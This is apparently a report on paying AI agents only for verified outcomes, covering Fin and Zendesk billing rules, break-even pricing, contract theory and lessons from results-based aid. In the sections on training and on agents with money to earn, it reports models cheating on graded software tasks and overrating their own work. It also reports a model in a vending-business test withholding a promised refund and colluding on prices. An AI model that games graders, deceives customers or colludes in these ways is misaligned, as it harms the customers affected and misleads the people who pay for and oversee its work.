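# Paying AI agents only for independently verified outcomes

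## What it means to pay an AI agent by outcome, and where it is done

Outcome payment means that a buyer pays for work only if it produces a stated result and a check confirms the result. Advertisers have long paid per click on the same principle, and sales teams per lead. Some sellers of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now charge this way.

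Suppose a shopper asks an online store about a late parcel. The store's AI agent, supplied by the customer-service software company Zendesk, finds the order and gives a delivery date, and the shopper does not write again. Within 72 hours, a second AI model reviews the conversation and judges whether the agent resolved the issue. If the model judges that it did, the store owes Zendesk between about $1.20 and $2, depending on how much volume the store has committed to buy. If the agent instead hands the shopper over to a human employee, the store owes nothing for the attempt. TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* and The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* describe these terms.

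In this example, the store is the payer, and Zendesk, which runs the agent and receives the money, is the provider. The outcome is the change the store wants, which is for the shopper's problem to be solved. Nobody can observe that directly, so the contract relies on an indicator, a measurable sign that stands in for the outcome. Here, the indicator is a conversation that ended without a human and passed the review. The second model is the verifier because payment depends on its verdict.

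An output, by contrast, is the countable thing the agent delivers, such as a closed ticket, and a ticket can close with the problem unsolved. The Pricing Conundrum points out that a shopper who gives up and buys from a competitor goes silent, just as a satisfied one does. The verdict is a false pass if the verifier approves the conversation with the shopper who gave up, and a false fail if it rejects one in which the agent solved the problem. A provider that raises the indicator without bringing about the outcome is gaming the indicator. The shopper knows better than anyone what happened, but is not a party to the contract and often gives no verdict.

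### How it differs from other prices

Most software companies used to charge by the seat, a flat fee for each employee with access. This suits agents less well than programs that people operate, because an agent may do the work of several employees or of none. Developers of AI models mostly charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, so the bill depends on the amount of computing. Charges per conversation or per action (a single step, such as updating a record) fall between the two. TNW and The Pricing Conundrum reported the prices below. Agentforce is the agent product of Salesforce, a large seller of business software.

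| Basis of the charge | Example | What the payer owes when the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Agentforce, $125 per user per month | The usual monthly fee |
| Token | Rates that vary by model | The price of every token the attempt used |
| Conversation | Agentforce at its launch, $2 per 24-hour session | $2 |
| Action | Agentforce, about $0.10 per action | About $0.10 for each action, including failed ones |
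| Outcome | Fin, a customer-service agent, $0.99 per resolved conversation | Nothing |

The right-hand column explains much of the appeal. Under token pricing, the payer also pays for an agent's retries. The investment firm ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) describes a surveyed company that budgeted ten cents a run for a workflow and saw the cost pass $1.50 as its agents repeated and corrected their own steps. TNW mentions a developer who ran a hundred agents in parallel and ran up $1.3 million in token charges in thirty days. Failure is common enough for this to matter. Almost half of the companies in the ICONIQ survey said that the agents they use internally need a human to step in on at least 30% of tasks.

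The older pricing methods can also create bad incentives. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), a paper on contracts for AI agents, notes that paying per token can encourage wordiness, and that a subscription can encourage a provider to accept lower quality to save money. Under outcome payment, the provider bears the cost of failed attempts and has to recover it from the successful ones. According to TNW, this is why prices per resolution are around a dollar rather than a cent.

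Sellers use the term "outcome-based" loosely. *AI Pricing*, by the consultancy Bain, proposes asking who loses money if the work turns out to be useless. If the payer does, the seller is charging for an output. By that test, a recommended sales lead is an output and a qualified lead is an outcome. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, announced in April 2026 that it was moving two agents to outcome-based pricing. One costs $0.50 per resolved conversation, which is at least close to an outcome. The other costs $1 per lead that it recommends for outreach, and The Pricing Conundrum observes that the customer owes that dollar even if the lead never buys anything.

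### Where sellers charge this way

Customer support was the first market for paying AI agents by outcome and is still the only settled one. According to Bain, this is because both sides can observe a resolved conversation, credit it to the agent and write it into a contract. The best-known seller is Fin, which was called Intercom until March 2026. Fin says it resolves more than two million incidents a week across about 12,000 client organisations (SiliconANGLE, *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B*, 2026). At the list price, that would come to roughly $2 million a week, though large clients presumably pay less. Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin on 10 September (Salesforce, 2026).

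Other sellers followed during the year. Adobe said in April that it would charge for agents only when they work (Bratton, 2026, *Adobe Says It Will Start Charging For AI Agents*). Outside customer support, examples are scattered, and Bain calls them individual bets. Riskified, which screens online orders for fraud, takes a percentage of the orders it approves and covers the loss if a cardholder later disputes the charge. Cognition, which sells a programming agent, promises business clients up to $10 million in credits if the engineering work it delivers is worth less than they paid, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*OpenAI新付费方式*, 2026). Checking this is much harder than checking whether a support ticket was closed, because the parties first have to agree on what the engineering was worth.

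OpenAI is the most prominent company to try this arrangement. On 30 August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that the company had in recent months given some major customers the option of paying only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support interaction. The evidence for this is thin. The report relied on one person with direct knowledge, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to 机器之心. TNW could not confirm the story and noted that the customers, terms and prices are all unknown. About a week later, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told an investor conference that the company was experimenting with prices based on business outcomes instead of use, according to Hu (2026), in *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*. Her statement confirms that the experiment exists,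 but its size is still unknown.

In July, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, predicted that corporate technology departments would turn their attention to outcome-based pricing within twelve months (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). Taylor has a stake in being right because he also co-founded Sierra, a customer-service company that has built its sales pitch on charging this way.

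Estimates of how many sellers charge by outcome depend heavily on what is measured. The most widely quoted figure, 23%, comes from the ICONIQ survey of more than 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. The share was 18% six months earlier and 2% in the second quarter of 2025, according to SaaStr's *The Execution Era of AI*. But the companies surveyed combine 1.7 pricing models on average, so the 23% includes firms for which outcome payment is a secondary pricing model. Bain classed about 10% of the units in which AI companies charge as outcomes, 55% as outputs and 35% as effort, such as tokens. The strictest measure comes from the pricing analyst Kyle Poyar, who surveyed some 230 software companies in April and May 2026. Only 5% of them charge for AI mainly by outcome, although 31% expect to by mid-2029, The Information reported.

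These numbers are compatible. Perhaps a quarter of AI software sellers offer some form of outcome pricing, and about one in twenty depend on it. The jump from 2% to 18% in about half a year is probably too steep to reflect only a change in practice, and some sellers may be relabeling output pricing as outcome pricing. In a May survey cited by TNW, 27% of buyers preferred outcome-based models and 43% preferred to pay by consumption. Poyar (Growth Unhinged, 2026) suspects that outcome pricing may work better as a marketing message than as a way to buy software, since many large companies care more about a predictable bill.

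Outcome-based pricing is much more common than verification by someone independent of the seller. Zendesk supplies both the agent and the model that reviews the agent's conversations. HubSpot typically counts a conversation as resolved after a period of silence, and its lead-finding agent determines which leads are worth recommending. Salesforce Ben, a trade news site, asks who ultimately decides whether a result is good enough to justify the charge under Sierra's pricing model. For most products on the market, the seller's own software decides, subject to any complaints from the payer. Riskified is a partial exception because a card payment dispute starts with the cardholder and goes through a bank, both independent of Riskified.

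*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a more independent arrangement, in which a smart contract, a program that releases money once coded conditions hold, would pay agents for finished tasks. Because such a program cannot assess the quality of complex work, an AI judge would pass or fail the result, and a fail would block the payment. More generally, *Teaming Up with AI* cautions that evaluating AI work is often itself done by AI and is generally noisy and costly.

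### Two decades of paying clinics and governments for results

Outcome pricing for agents is too recent to have much of a record, but foreign aid donors began paying for outcomes around 2000. They released part of their money only after recipients had achieved agreed results, a practice generally called results-based financing. *Payment by Results in Aid* (Dijkstra, 2023), a review of 48 studies, traces the change to two frustrations. Donors who paid for inputs such as buildings and training could not show taxpayers what the money had achieved, and governments that promised reforms in return for aid often carried them out only on paper, or not at all. Paying after the results was meant to solve both problems and let recipients choose their own methods.

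The schemes differ in who pays whom. In results-based aid, a donor pays a national government. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, has paid countries a set amount for each additional child vaccinated. In performance-based financing, a ministry or fund, usually with donor money, pays individual clinics and hospitals a fee for each service that a verifier confirms, often with an adjustment for quality. A clinic in Nigeria would earn a set fee for each birth at the facility and a smaller one for each antenatal visit. The clinic reports its totals and is paid after a verifier compares them with its records. Some schemes add counter-verification, in which a second, independent checker re-examines a sample of what the first one approved.

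De Walque, Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in the World Bank report *Improving Effective Coverage in Health*, describe performance-based financing as performance pay combined with more autonomy for health facilities, more transparency and a role for the local community. The programmes in Nigeria, Cameroon, Rwanda and Zimbabwe each covered millions of households, and a World Bank trust fund funded many impact evaluations, some of which randomly assigned facilities to the scheme. The results were mixed, but a well-documented failure can be as useful as a success for designing payments to AI agents.

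The comparison is useful because the contracts have the same structure. Dijkstra says payers tie money to results when the two sides may want somewhat different things and the payer cannot observe the other side's effort. A health ministry cannot watch a rural clinic, and a store manager cannot read ten thousand support conversations. Each pays on a count that somebody must be paid to verify. In both cases, the patient or shopper the work is for is not a party to the contract. Payment also drifts from outcomes to outputs in both. Dijkstra found that donors tend to choose indicators that recipients can easily reach, so that the money keeps flowing, and HubSpot similarly charges for recommended leads, not sales.

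The differences are just as real, and they do not all point the same way.

- **Speed.** A clinic may attend a few dozen births in a month. Fin's agent closes two million incidents in a week, so a flaw in the indicator can run up a large bill before anyone notices it.
- **Copies.** Every clinic has its own staff and habits, whereas thousands of payers may use the same agent. A trick that fools the verifier once will probably work everywhere. On the other hand, a test of one copy is informative about all the others, which is not true of clinics.
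- **Cheap records.** Agents can log everything they do at almost no cost, while a health verifier may have to drive to a village and leaf through a paper register. The provider's own system usually writes the log, however, just as the clinic's own staff fill in the register.
- **No personal income.** Performance pay can reach a nurse's pocket and change what that nurse does the next morning. An agent earns nothing. The money reaches the company behind it, and affects the agent only through the way the company trains, instructs and deploys it.

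Health workers and software companies also differ in what they control. De Walque and colleagues stress that health workers don't control much of what determines the quality of care. A software company can rewrite its own agent, but it can't rewrite a client's returns policy or clean up a client's database. The two also differ in their aims. A provider of AI agents is normally a commercial firm, while many of the clinics were public or charitable bodies that already shared the donor's aims. Dijkstra considers payment by results most appropriate where the two sides' aims differ at the outset, which favours its use with software companies, but warns that this difference also raises the risk of gaming.

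Whether the arrangement can work for AI agents therefore depends on how success is checked. The payer has to tie payment to an outside verifier's judgment of success without encouraging providers to claim successes they have not had, pressure the verifier, or neglect anything the verifier doesn't check.

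## How success-only payment changes what providers and their agents do

A provider that earns nothing from failures has to charge enough for each success to cover them. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, one success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the break-even price per success is c/p. An agent that costs $2 per attempt breaks even at $4 per success if it succeeds half of the time, and at $20 if it succeeds one time in ten.

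Retrying does not change this price if every try has the same chance of success, but in practice the chances differ because some tasks are beyond the agent. Suppose a payer has 100 tasks, and the agent has an 80% chance of success on each try at 50 of them and no chance on the rest. The first round yields 40 successes at a cost of 2.5c each. A second round, on the 60 remaining tasks, yields only eight more, at 7.5c each. A provider that earns 3c per success will stop after the first round, leaving those eight tasks undone. An attempt is worth making only if p times the price exceeds c, so providers have a reason to prefer easy cases.

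### How fast the break-even price can move

The best public record of p for paid work is the *Remote Labor Index*. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design and game development, and gave AI agents the same briefs and files. Human evaluators then compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it, which is close to the test for payment under an outcome contract.

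In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a pass rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the successor model, Fable 5.2. If the cost of an attempt had stayed the same, the break-even price would have fallen by about 94% in thirteen months.

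| Agent | Success rate | Break-even price at $10 per attempt | Break-even price if every attempt used its full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | $400 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $160 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $120 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $63 | $949 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $24 | Unknown |

The last column shows why the real fall was probably smaller. The Center for AI Safety let each agent spend up to $50 per project, but raised the limit to $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The column uses these caps rather than measured costs, so its figures are upper limits. Still, Fable 5 had three times the budget of Opus 4.8 but less than twice its success rate. For comparison, the human professionals' projects cost $632.60 on average, with a median of $200.

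Anthropic cut Fable 5.2's token prices by a fifth, but the model uses nearly four times as many tokens as the median competing system on tests run by Artificial Analysis, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). Each task in those tests, which are different from the freelance projects, cost $26.54 and took 45 minutes on average. The model is also less effective at its cheaper settings, according to the French trade publication LeMagIT in *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026). A provider can often raise p by accepting a higher c, but it gains only if p rises by the larger proportion.

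The success rate also depends on who sets the standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If p is zero, the provider can't break even at any price. A lenient verifier lowers the break-even price, because the p that matters to the provider is the chance of approval. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched the human evaluators on older models but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the humans' 6.25%. If that judge decided payment, GPT-5.5's break-even price would fall by almost two thirds without any improvement in the work.

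Long fixed-price contracts are therefore risky for both sides. A payer who agreed to $63 per success when p was 15.8% would be overpaying once p reached 41.3%. A provider that set its price expecting progress that never came would lose money on every job. According to Activant's *The Digital Payroll* (2026), Parloa, which sells customer-service agents, objects that under outcome pricing the seller keeps the efficiency gains while the customer's bill stays flat. That is true until the contract is up for renewal or a cheaper competitor appears.

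### Selling below break-even

The company behind Fin, then called Intercom, bet on such progress. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, described the launch in *The Customer Service Revolution*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution: "I was told it was gonna cost $1.21 per resolution." McCabe charged $0.99 anyway, partly because the number was attractive, and lost money on each resolution. Aisling O'Reilly, the company's head of pricing, told the payments company Stripe that buyers were reluctant to pay for something that might not work.

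The loss had a lot to do with failed attempts. O'Reilly explains in Chargebee's *How Fin is rebuilding FP&A for outcome-based AI* that costs grow with the number of conversations Fin joins, whether or not it resolves them. Tommy Bettles, the company's finance chief for planning, says Fin's resolution rate was "in the 30s" at launch and is now in the high 60s. Poyar puts the starting rate at about 25%. If the estimate of $1.21 per resolution assumed a rate between 25% and 35%, each conversation cost roughly 30 to 42 cents. At a 67% rate, each resolution would cost 45 to 63 cents, well below the $0.99 price.

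That calculation assumes a constant cost per conversation, but the actual cost changed. Tokens became cheaper, while Fin took on harder questions and used more tokens. McCabe says margins nevertheless turned positive fairly quickly and reached levels usual for software.

McCabe argues for this pricing because it rewards improvement. If Fin resolves two million issues a week at a rate of 67%, it handles about three million conversations. Raising the rate by one percentage point would add about 30,000 resolutions a week, worth about $30,000 at list price. A provider paid per conversation would earn nothing extra directly, though it might keep more customers. But a provider paid for improvement doesn't have to pass the savings on to its customers. McCabe says a resolution by human staff costs Intercom $26, and has heard of companies that report $5. Both figures are well above c/p, which leaves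 the provider room to raise its price, and McCabe expects to charge more than $0.99 for resolutions that save an hour of work.

### How much of the pay should depend on the result

Intercom could afford to lose money for a while, but many providers cannot, and uncertain income hurts them even when the average is good. A provider that attempts ten projects has a 78% chance of earning nothing if its success rate is 2.5%, compared with about 0.5% if its success rate is 41.3%.

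Economists have a standard model of this problem. The payer offers

pay = s + b × measured result

where s is a fixed sum and b is the share of the measured result, in dollars of value, that goes to the provider. The measured result is the provider's effort, e, plus noise with an average of zero and a variance of v. Effort means anything costly that improves results, such as a better model or more engineering. Noise is everything else that moves the measurement. Effort costs ke²/2, so a higher k means that the cost of extra effort climbs more steeply. The last term, r, is risk aversion, or how much the provider dislikes uncertain income. The uncertain part of its pay has variance b²v, and carrying that risk costs it the equivalent of rb²v/2.

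The provider chooses its effort first. One more unit brings in b and costs ke, so it stops at e = b/k. The payer has to set s high enough for the provider to accept, and therefore ends up covering the cost of both the effort and the risk. The total gain from the contract is

b/k − b²/(2k) − rb²v/2

which is the value of the effort, minus its cost, minus the cost of the risk. The payer does best by choosing the b that makes this total as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/k − b/k − rbv = 0, and so

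b = 1/(1 + rkv).

With no noise, or with a provider indifferent to risk, b equals 1 and the provider should bear the whole result. If r = 0.5, k = 1 and v = 2, with money in thousands of dollars, the best share is one half. If the noise, v, rises to 8, the best share falls to one fifth and effort falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Noise outside the provider's control weakens the case for paying by results, even when the measurement is right on average. Holmström and Milgrom (1987) worked out conditions under which a linear contract like this one is the best available.

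Success-only payment sets s to zero, so the provider can recover the cost of risk only by charging more than c/p. Activant reports Parloa's complaint that sellers add a premium for uncertainty over who caused a result, and that the premium stays in the contract after performance stabilizes. Parloa has an interest in saying so, but a premium for uncertainty also follows from the model.

A large software provider can accept a higher b than a clinic can, because chance moves its total by a smaller proportion. Fin handles three million conversations a week and resolves 67% of them. If the conversations were independent of each other, chance alone would move its weekly total by only about 800 resolutions either way. A clinic with thirty births in an average month would see swings of five or six, close to a fifth of its total. Volume protects a provider only against noise that differs from case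 to case. If a client's order database fails for a day, thousands of conversations fail together.

A contract can remove some of that shared noise. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) showed that a signal belongs in a contract if it carries information about effort beyond what the result already gives, even if the provider doesn't control it. For example, a record of database outages helps separate bad luck from poor work. In the linear model, using a signal that has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise cuts the noise's variance to 36% of the original. In the example with v = 2, this raises the best share from 0.50 to about 0.74.

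By this standard, a contract that pays on one pass-or-fail verdict usually ignores useful information. It may still be worthwhile, because every extra signal gives the parties another thing to dispute, and McCabe says that Intercom chose simple pricing after complicated pricing had confused its customers. Holmström also assumes that both sides can observe the signal, but the provider's own software writes most logs of an agent's work. The simple model leaves out false reports, and it leaves out work that has several parts when the contract measures only one.

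### From the payment to the agent

The effort in the linear model is the provider's, and its most direct way to change its agent's work is to use another AI model. Fin's product managers now see what each feature costs to run, and Bettles told Chargebee that a "Honda Civic problem" does not need a Ferrari. In 2026 Intercom also replaced the outside model that wrote Fin's answers with its own, Apex. Its *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that one large gaming client's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight, and that Apex is far cheaper to run. Even at the same cost per conversation, that increase would lower the break-even price by 9%, though the result comes from a single client that Intercom chose to report.

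Providers can also spend more on each attempt. For the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that reviewed the first one's work as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the reviewer approved it or the money ran out. This improved results, partly because the working agents tended to overrate their work. Under success-only payment, the provider will pay for another round if the gain in p is worth more than the round costs.

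The same reasoning applies to instructions, where it can work against the customer. Suppose Fin is about to hand a shopper over to a human, and one more automated reply would cost the provider five cents. At $0.99 per resolution, the reply pays for itself if it has about a 5% chance of ending the conversation in a billable way. The shopper's time isn't part of this calculation. A provider might still hand over early to protect its reputation, but the payment alone gives it a reason to keep trying.

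Success-only payment has its most lasting effect through training. Intercom trained Apex with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and based the scores on real resolution outcomes, according to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Fin reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions for the next version, Apex 2.0, after further training on new data. Nearly the same event triggers the bill and shapes the model, so a false pass can distort training as well as billing. Stripe describes a resolution as a conversation in which the customer either confirms that the answer helped or stops asking. If the training scores also count silence as success, Apex is rewarded when customers give up as well as when it helps them.

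### Training as a form of payment

Reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks is the closest thing to paying the model itself. The model tries the same task several times, and a program called a grader scores each try, for example by running the model's code. Training then adjusts the model to make the high-scoring tries more likely. Scale AI's *Scaling enterprise agent performance with reinforcement learning via verifiable feedback loops* describes a commercial use, in which models learned to turn plain-language questions into database queries for a global insurance company, using 506 expert-written examples.

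Scale AI used a method that compares each attempt with the others in its group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and a pass scores 1 and a fail 0. If two pass, the average is 0.25. Training then favours the two passes, which are 0.75 above the average, and discourages the six fails, which are 0.25 below it. If all eight fail, the scores are all the same and the model has nothing to learn from. This is why OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, warns that a model which never succeeds at a task cannot improve at it this way. At a success rate of 2.5%, about 82% of such groups would contain no success, compared with about 1% at a success rate of 41.3%. A low p therefore makes an agent hard to improve as well as expensive to sell by the outcome.

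When a model is trained on graded tasks, as with outcome payment, a failed try earns nothing however much work it took, and a false pass earns as much as a real one. OpenAI advises developers to make tasks hard to guess, because a model that guesses correctly is rewarded for faulty reasoning. Models can also learn to exploit the grader. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

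A training score resembles a bonus, but the training procedure uses it to change the model, which cannot save it, spend it or turn down the job because the terms are poor. In the linear model, the payer limits b because the provider dislikes risk and has to be persuaded to sign. Neither reason applies to training, so a developer cannot use the formula to decide how hard to train against a noisy grader. Training also works more slowly than a bonus, because a deployed model usually stays the same until its developer trains or installs a new version. The developer normally picks the grader, so an independent verifier's verdicts affect training only if the developer decides to use them.

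### Agents with money to earn

A model could respond to the mere mention of payment, since it learned from text by people who do. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 3*, tested this by promising models tips for correct answers to difficult exam questions, and by threatening them. Neither had a significant effect on overall accuracy, though answers to some individual questions got better and others got worse, in ways that would have been hard to predict. The promises were only words in a prompt, and the test measured accuracy on short questions, so it provides little evidence about persistence over a long job.

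In another experiment, *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave models $500 to run a simulated vending-machine business and scored them on their final net worth. The prospect of earnings did not make the models reliable. Some made a profit in most runs, but every model also had runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule.

A stronger model later ran the business much better but treated its customers worse. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which runs the test, reported on Claude Opus 4.6. The model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a refund and then decided not to send it. In a version with competing machines, it also coordinated prices with its rivals.

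The model's instructions gave the balance as its goal, and the experiment did not compare agents that could keep their earnings with agents that could not, so these results don't show that the model wanted the money. Whether or not it did, a provider that passes its own incentive on to its agent, by telling the agent to maximise paid resolutions, may get conduct it never asked for.

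## Defining the outcome that triggers payment

If a provider trains its agent to produce paid resolutions, the agent will learn to produce whatever meets the contract's definition of a resolution. The two best-documented definitions are Fin's and Zendesk's, which differ mainly in what each company concludes when a shopper stops writing.

### What Fin bills for

Fin's billing rules, still published under the company's old name, Intercom, allow one charge per conversation, usually $0.99. A resolution is confirmed when the shopper responds to Fin's last answer with something like "OK, thanks", and assumed when the shopper leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Intercom's *Fin pricing*, which covers companies that run Fin inside another vendor's help-desk software, requires 24 hours of silence for an assumed resolution.

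Since 12 March 2026, payers have also owed $0.99 when Fin completes a planned handoff. The payer writes a procedure for a type of case, such as a disputed charge, that ends with an instruction to pass the conversation to an employee. Fin must complete the steps and hand over the conversation for the fee to apply.

Several clauses protect the payer. A greeting doesn't count as an answer. Intercom charges nothing if Fin ends on a clarifying question and the shopper never replies, or if Fin detects frustration and escalates on its own initiative. If the shopper later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge, even in a later billing period.

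Other clauses favour the provider. If a frustrated shopper leaves silently, the payer owes $0.99. On the phone, the payer owes $1.99 once a caller has received an answer and the call ends "for any reason", which would include a dropped line. The rules also conflict when a shopper asks for a human. Intercom promises not to charge in that case, but if the payer has set Fin to collect information before it hands over and the shopper gives up during those questions, Intercom counts a resolution and charges for it.

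### What Zendesk bills for

Since 18 May 2026, Zendesk has sorted the conversations its agent helps with into three tiers. If a human finishes the job, the conversation is an assisted escalation and is free. Otherwise, a language model reviews the conversation after 72 hours of silence. Zendesk charges for the conversation if it passes, which makes it a verified resolution. If it fails, it is a contained resolution and is free.

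The new tiers changed Zendesk's reporting more than its billing. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) says customers will "continue" to pay only for verified resolutions, but the resolution rate on their dashboards now includes contained ones. If a store has 100 conversations, of which 50 are verified resolutions, 15 are contained and the rest go to staff, its reported rate rises from 50% to 65% even though the agent performs no differently.

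Fin would probably bill all 65 of those conversations, for a total of $64.35, because the 15 contained ones fit its definition of an assumed resolution. A Zendesk listing on the marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives a price of $1.50 per resolution, so the 50 verified conversations would cost $75. The store would therefore pay more under Zendesk's stricter definition, at $1.50 per verified resolution compared with about $1.29 for Fin.

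| Event | Who judges | What the seller takes silence to prove | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin, confirmed resolution | The shopper, through a reply that Fin's software interprets | Nothing, since the shopper replied | $0.99 |
| Fin, assumed resolution | Nobody; the software registers that the shopper has left | The answer helped | $0.99 |
| Fin, planned handoff | Fin's software, which records that the procedure reached its last step | Nothing | $0.99 |
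| Zendesk, verified resolution | Zendesk's language model | The conversation is ready for review | About $1.20 to $2 |
| Zendesk, contained resolution | The same model, which did not pass the conversation | The shopper asked for nothing more | None |

Zendesk (2026) describes its verified resolutions as "independently confirmed", although Zendesk runs the model that confirms them. The model can also make mistakes, and even a perfect model would miss some failures because it sees only the conversation. If the agent gives a shopper a plausible but wrong delivery date, the conversation looks the same as one with the right date. Zendesk's model can catch an answer that ignores the question, which Fin's silence rule cannot, but neither company learns whether the parcel arrived.

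### A dispute over who solved the problem

In January 2025, a customer complained on Intercom's forum about paying for the mistakes of Fin, Intercom's AI agent (bosbeest, 2025, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*). The customer's firm makes photo equipment for theme parks and museums. When a machine breaks down, visitors queue and the venue loses money. Fin sometimes gave such a venue a list of useless steps, and the firm's staff then corrected it. Intercom counted those conversations as assumed resolutions and charged for them, because the venue had received an answer and had not yet asked for a human.

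According to bosbeest, Intercom explained that a dishonest payer could otherwise avoid the $0.99 fee by interrupting every good answer before the shopper confirmed it. But an honest payer could avoid the fee only by having staff watch a stressed client try the wrong steps until the client asked for a person. Two other customers in the thread believed that Intercom did not charge in such cases, so the definition was unclear even to people paying under it.

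A regional outage in February made matters worse. When clients wrote in, staff already knew the cause, but each early reply from them could cost about a dollar. Intercom's support engineers recommended better documentation, new instructions for Fin, a banner announcing the outage, or switching Fin off during the outage. But bosbeest objected that nobody can document a failure they didn't foresee. In May one of the engineers conceded that stepping in "should be seen as good judgment, not something to be penalized."

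On 21 May 2025, Intercom announced at a product event that it would not charge if an employee replied after Fin. Customers celebrated in a discussion thread. Within two weeks, Intercom withdrew the promise, called it a "misstep" in how it had described its billing, and confirmed that the old rule still applied. In the follow-up thread, bosbeest (2025, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*) objected that the promise had appeared on a large slide beside the company's chief product officer. Aisling O'Reilly, replying for Intercom, admitted the mistake and said the company was considering changes to how it measures resolutions.

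The same thread contains a small audit. Over four weeks, Fin took part in 40 of the firm's conversations and marked 16 as resolved. By bosbeest's count, Fin had not solved nine of those 16, so the real resolution rate was 17.5%, not the reported 40%. (The thread gives 12.5%, which does not match its counts.) At list price, the firm would have paid $15.84 in total, or $2.26 for each of the seven real resolutions. The nine wrong charges came to less than $9, so the damage to the firm's service probably mattered more than the money.

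This count comes from one unhappy customer, and the products were unusually hard to support. evidueMaker (2026) asked other customers for similar figures in the thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*. One customer with about 2,000 conversations a month had audited Fin and typically found only a handful of false resolutions, mostly where shoppers had not followed good advice. The same definition can therefore work well for one payer and badly for another.

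As of late November 2026, the rule is largely unchanged. If Fin has answered and the shopper has not asked for more help, the payer still owes the fee when an employee takes over or closes the conversation. There is no charge if Fin said it had no answer before the employee stepped in. During the dispute, Sher's help page, *Fin AI Agent resolutions*, also counted a resolution when an employee answered a shopper's follow-up question before Fin could. That clause is gone, and a follow-up question now counts as a request for help, so employees who wait for one can apparently step in without a charge.

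### How payers can game the definition

Intercom's fear was reasonable. If an employee costs $30 an hour, $0.99 buys about two minutes of work. A payer could save money by letting Fin write the answer and having an employee add a single line before the shopper confirms it, and a script could add that line for nothing. The temptation grows with the price. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* describes an invented contract in which a store pays $5 million for 250,000 resolved refund cases, or $20 each. At that price and the same wage, the store could have an employee spend up to 40 minutes interfering with a case without losing money.

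Thresholds also give both sides a reason to manipulate the count. In a second invented contract from Deloitte, the store pays $18,000 for any month in which the agent resolves at least 80% of eligible refund requests, $12,000 for a rate in the 60s, and nothing below 60%. With 1,000 eligible requests, the 600th success raises the payment from nothing to $12,000. Near the end of a month, the store could avoid that payment by having its staff take over a few easy cases, and the provider could secure it by arguing that a few hard ones were ineligible.

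Intercom charges for a Fin handoff if the instruction to hand over is part of a procedure, but not if it is a general escalation rule for the whole account. A payer who can get the same handoff either way saves $0.99 by choosing the general rule.

In the 2025 thread, user Peter Moriarty proposed letting staff override Fin without charge and investigating accounts that did so unusually often. This would be better than charging for every override, but a high rate can also mean that the agent is bad. The photo-equipment firm would have overridden 56% of its supposed resolutions, all with good reason by its own account. A provider can use the rate to choose which accounts to investigate, but somebody has to read a sample of the conversations to learn which side is at fault.

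### Where on the chain to measure

Dijkstra calls the steps between an activity and its final result a results chain. When a parcel is late, for example, the agent finds the order and gives the shopper a delivery date, the parcel arrives, and the shopper stays with the store. The contract has to name one link in this chain as the indicator that triggers payment.

Dijkstra describes a trade-off between indicators that recipients can influence and indicators that matter. A government can raise school enrolment, but enrolled children may not learn much. Learning matters more, but it also depends on many things a school does not control. Paying for an early step, such as enrolment, also prescribes how recipients should work, which leaves them less room to find a better way. For a support agent, sending an answer is an early step and keeping the shopper as a customer is a late one. A resolution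 falls between them, which is probably why it became the usual basis for payment.

A scheme in Ghana shows what can happen when payers choose links that are too early. From 2008, four foreign donors and the government gave districts money partly based on whether they published accounts, held meetings and met similar conditions. The donors reasoned that district officials could control these things. The share of districts that met the minimum conditions rose from 36% in 2008 to 96% in 2013. But when researchers later compared 216 districts' scores in the scheme with a separate index of their public services, the correlation was only 0.11. In one district, officials had written minutes for meetings that never took place. A planned handoff is a similarly early link because it shows that Fin followed the steps, but not whether anyone solved the shopper's problem.

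### Partial completion and predictable income

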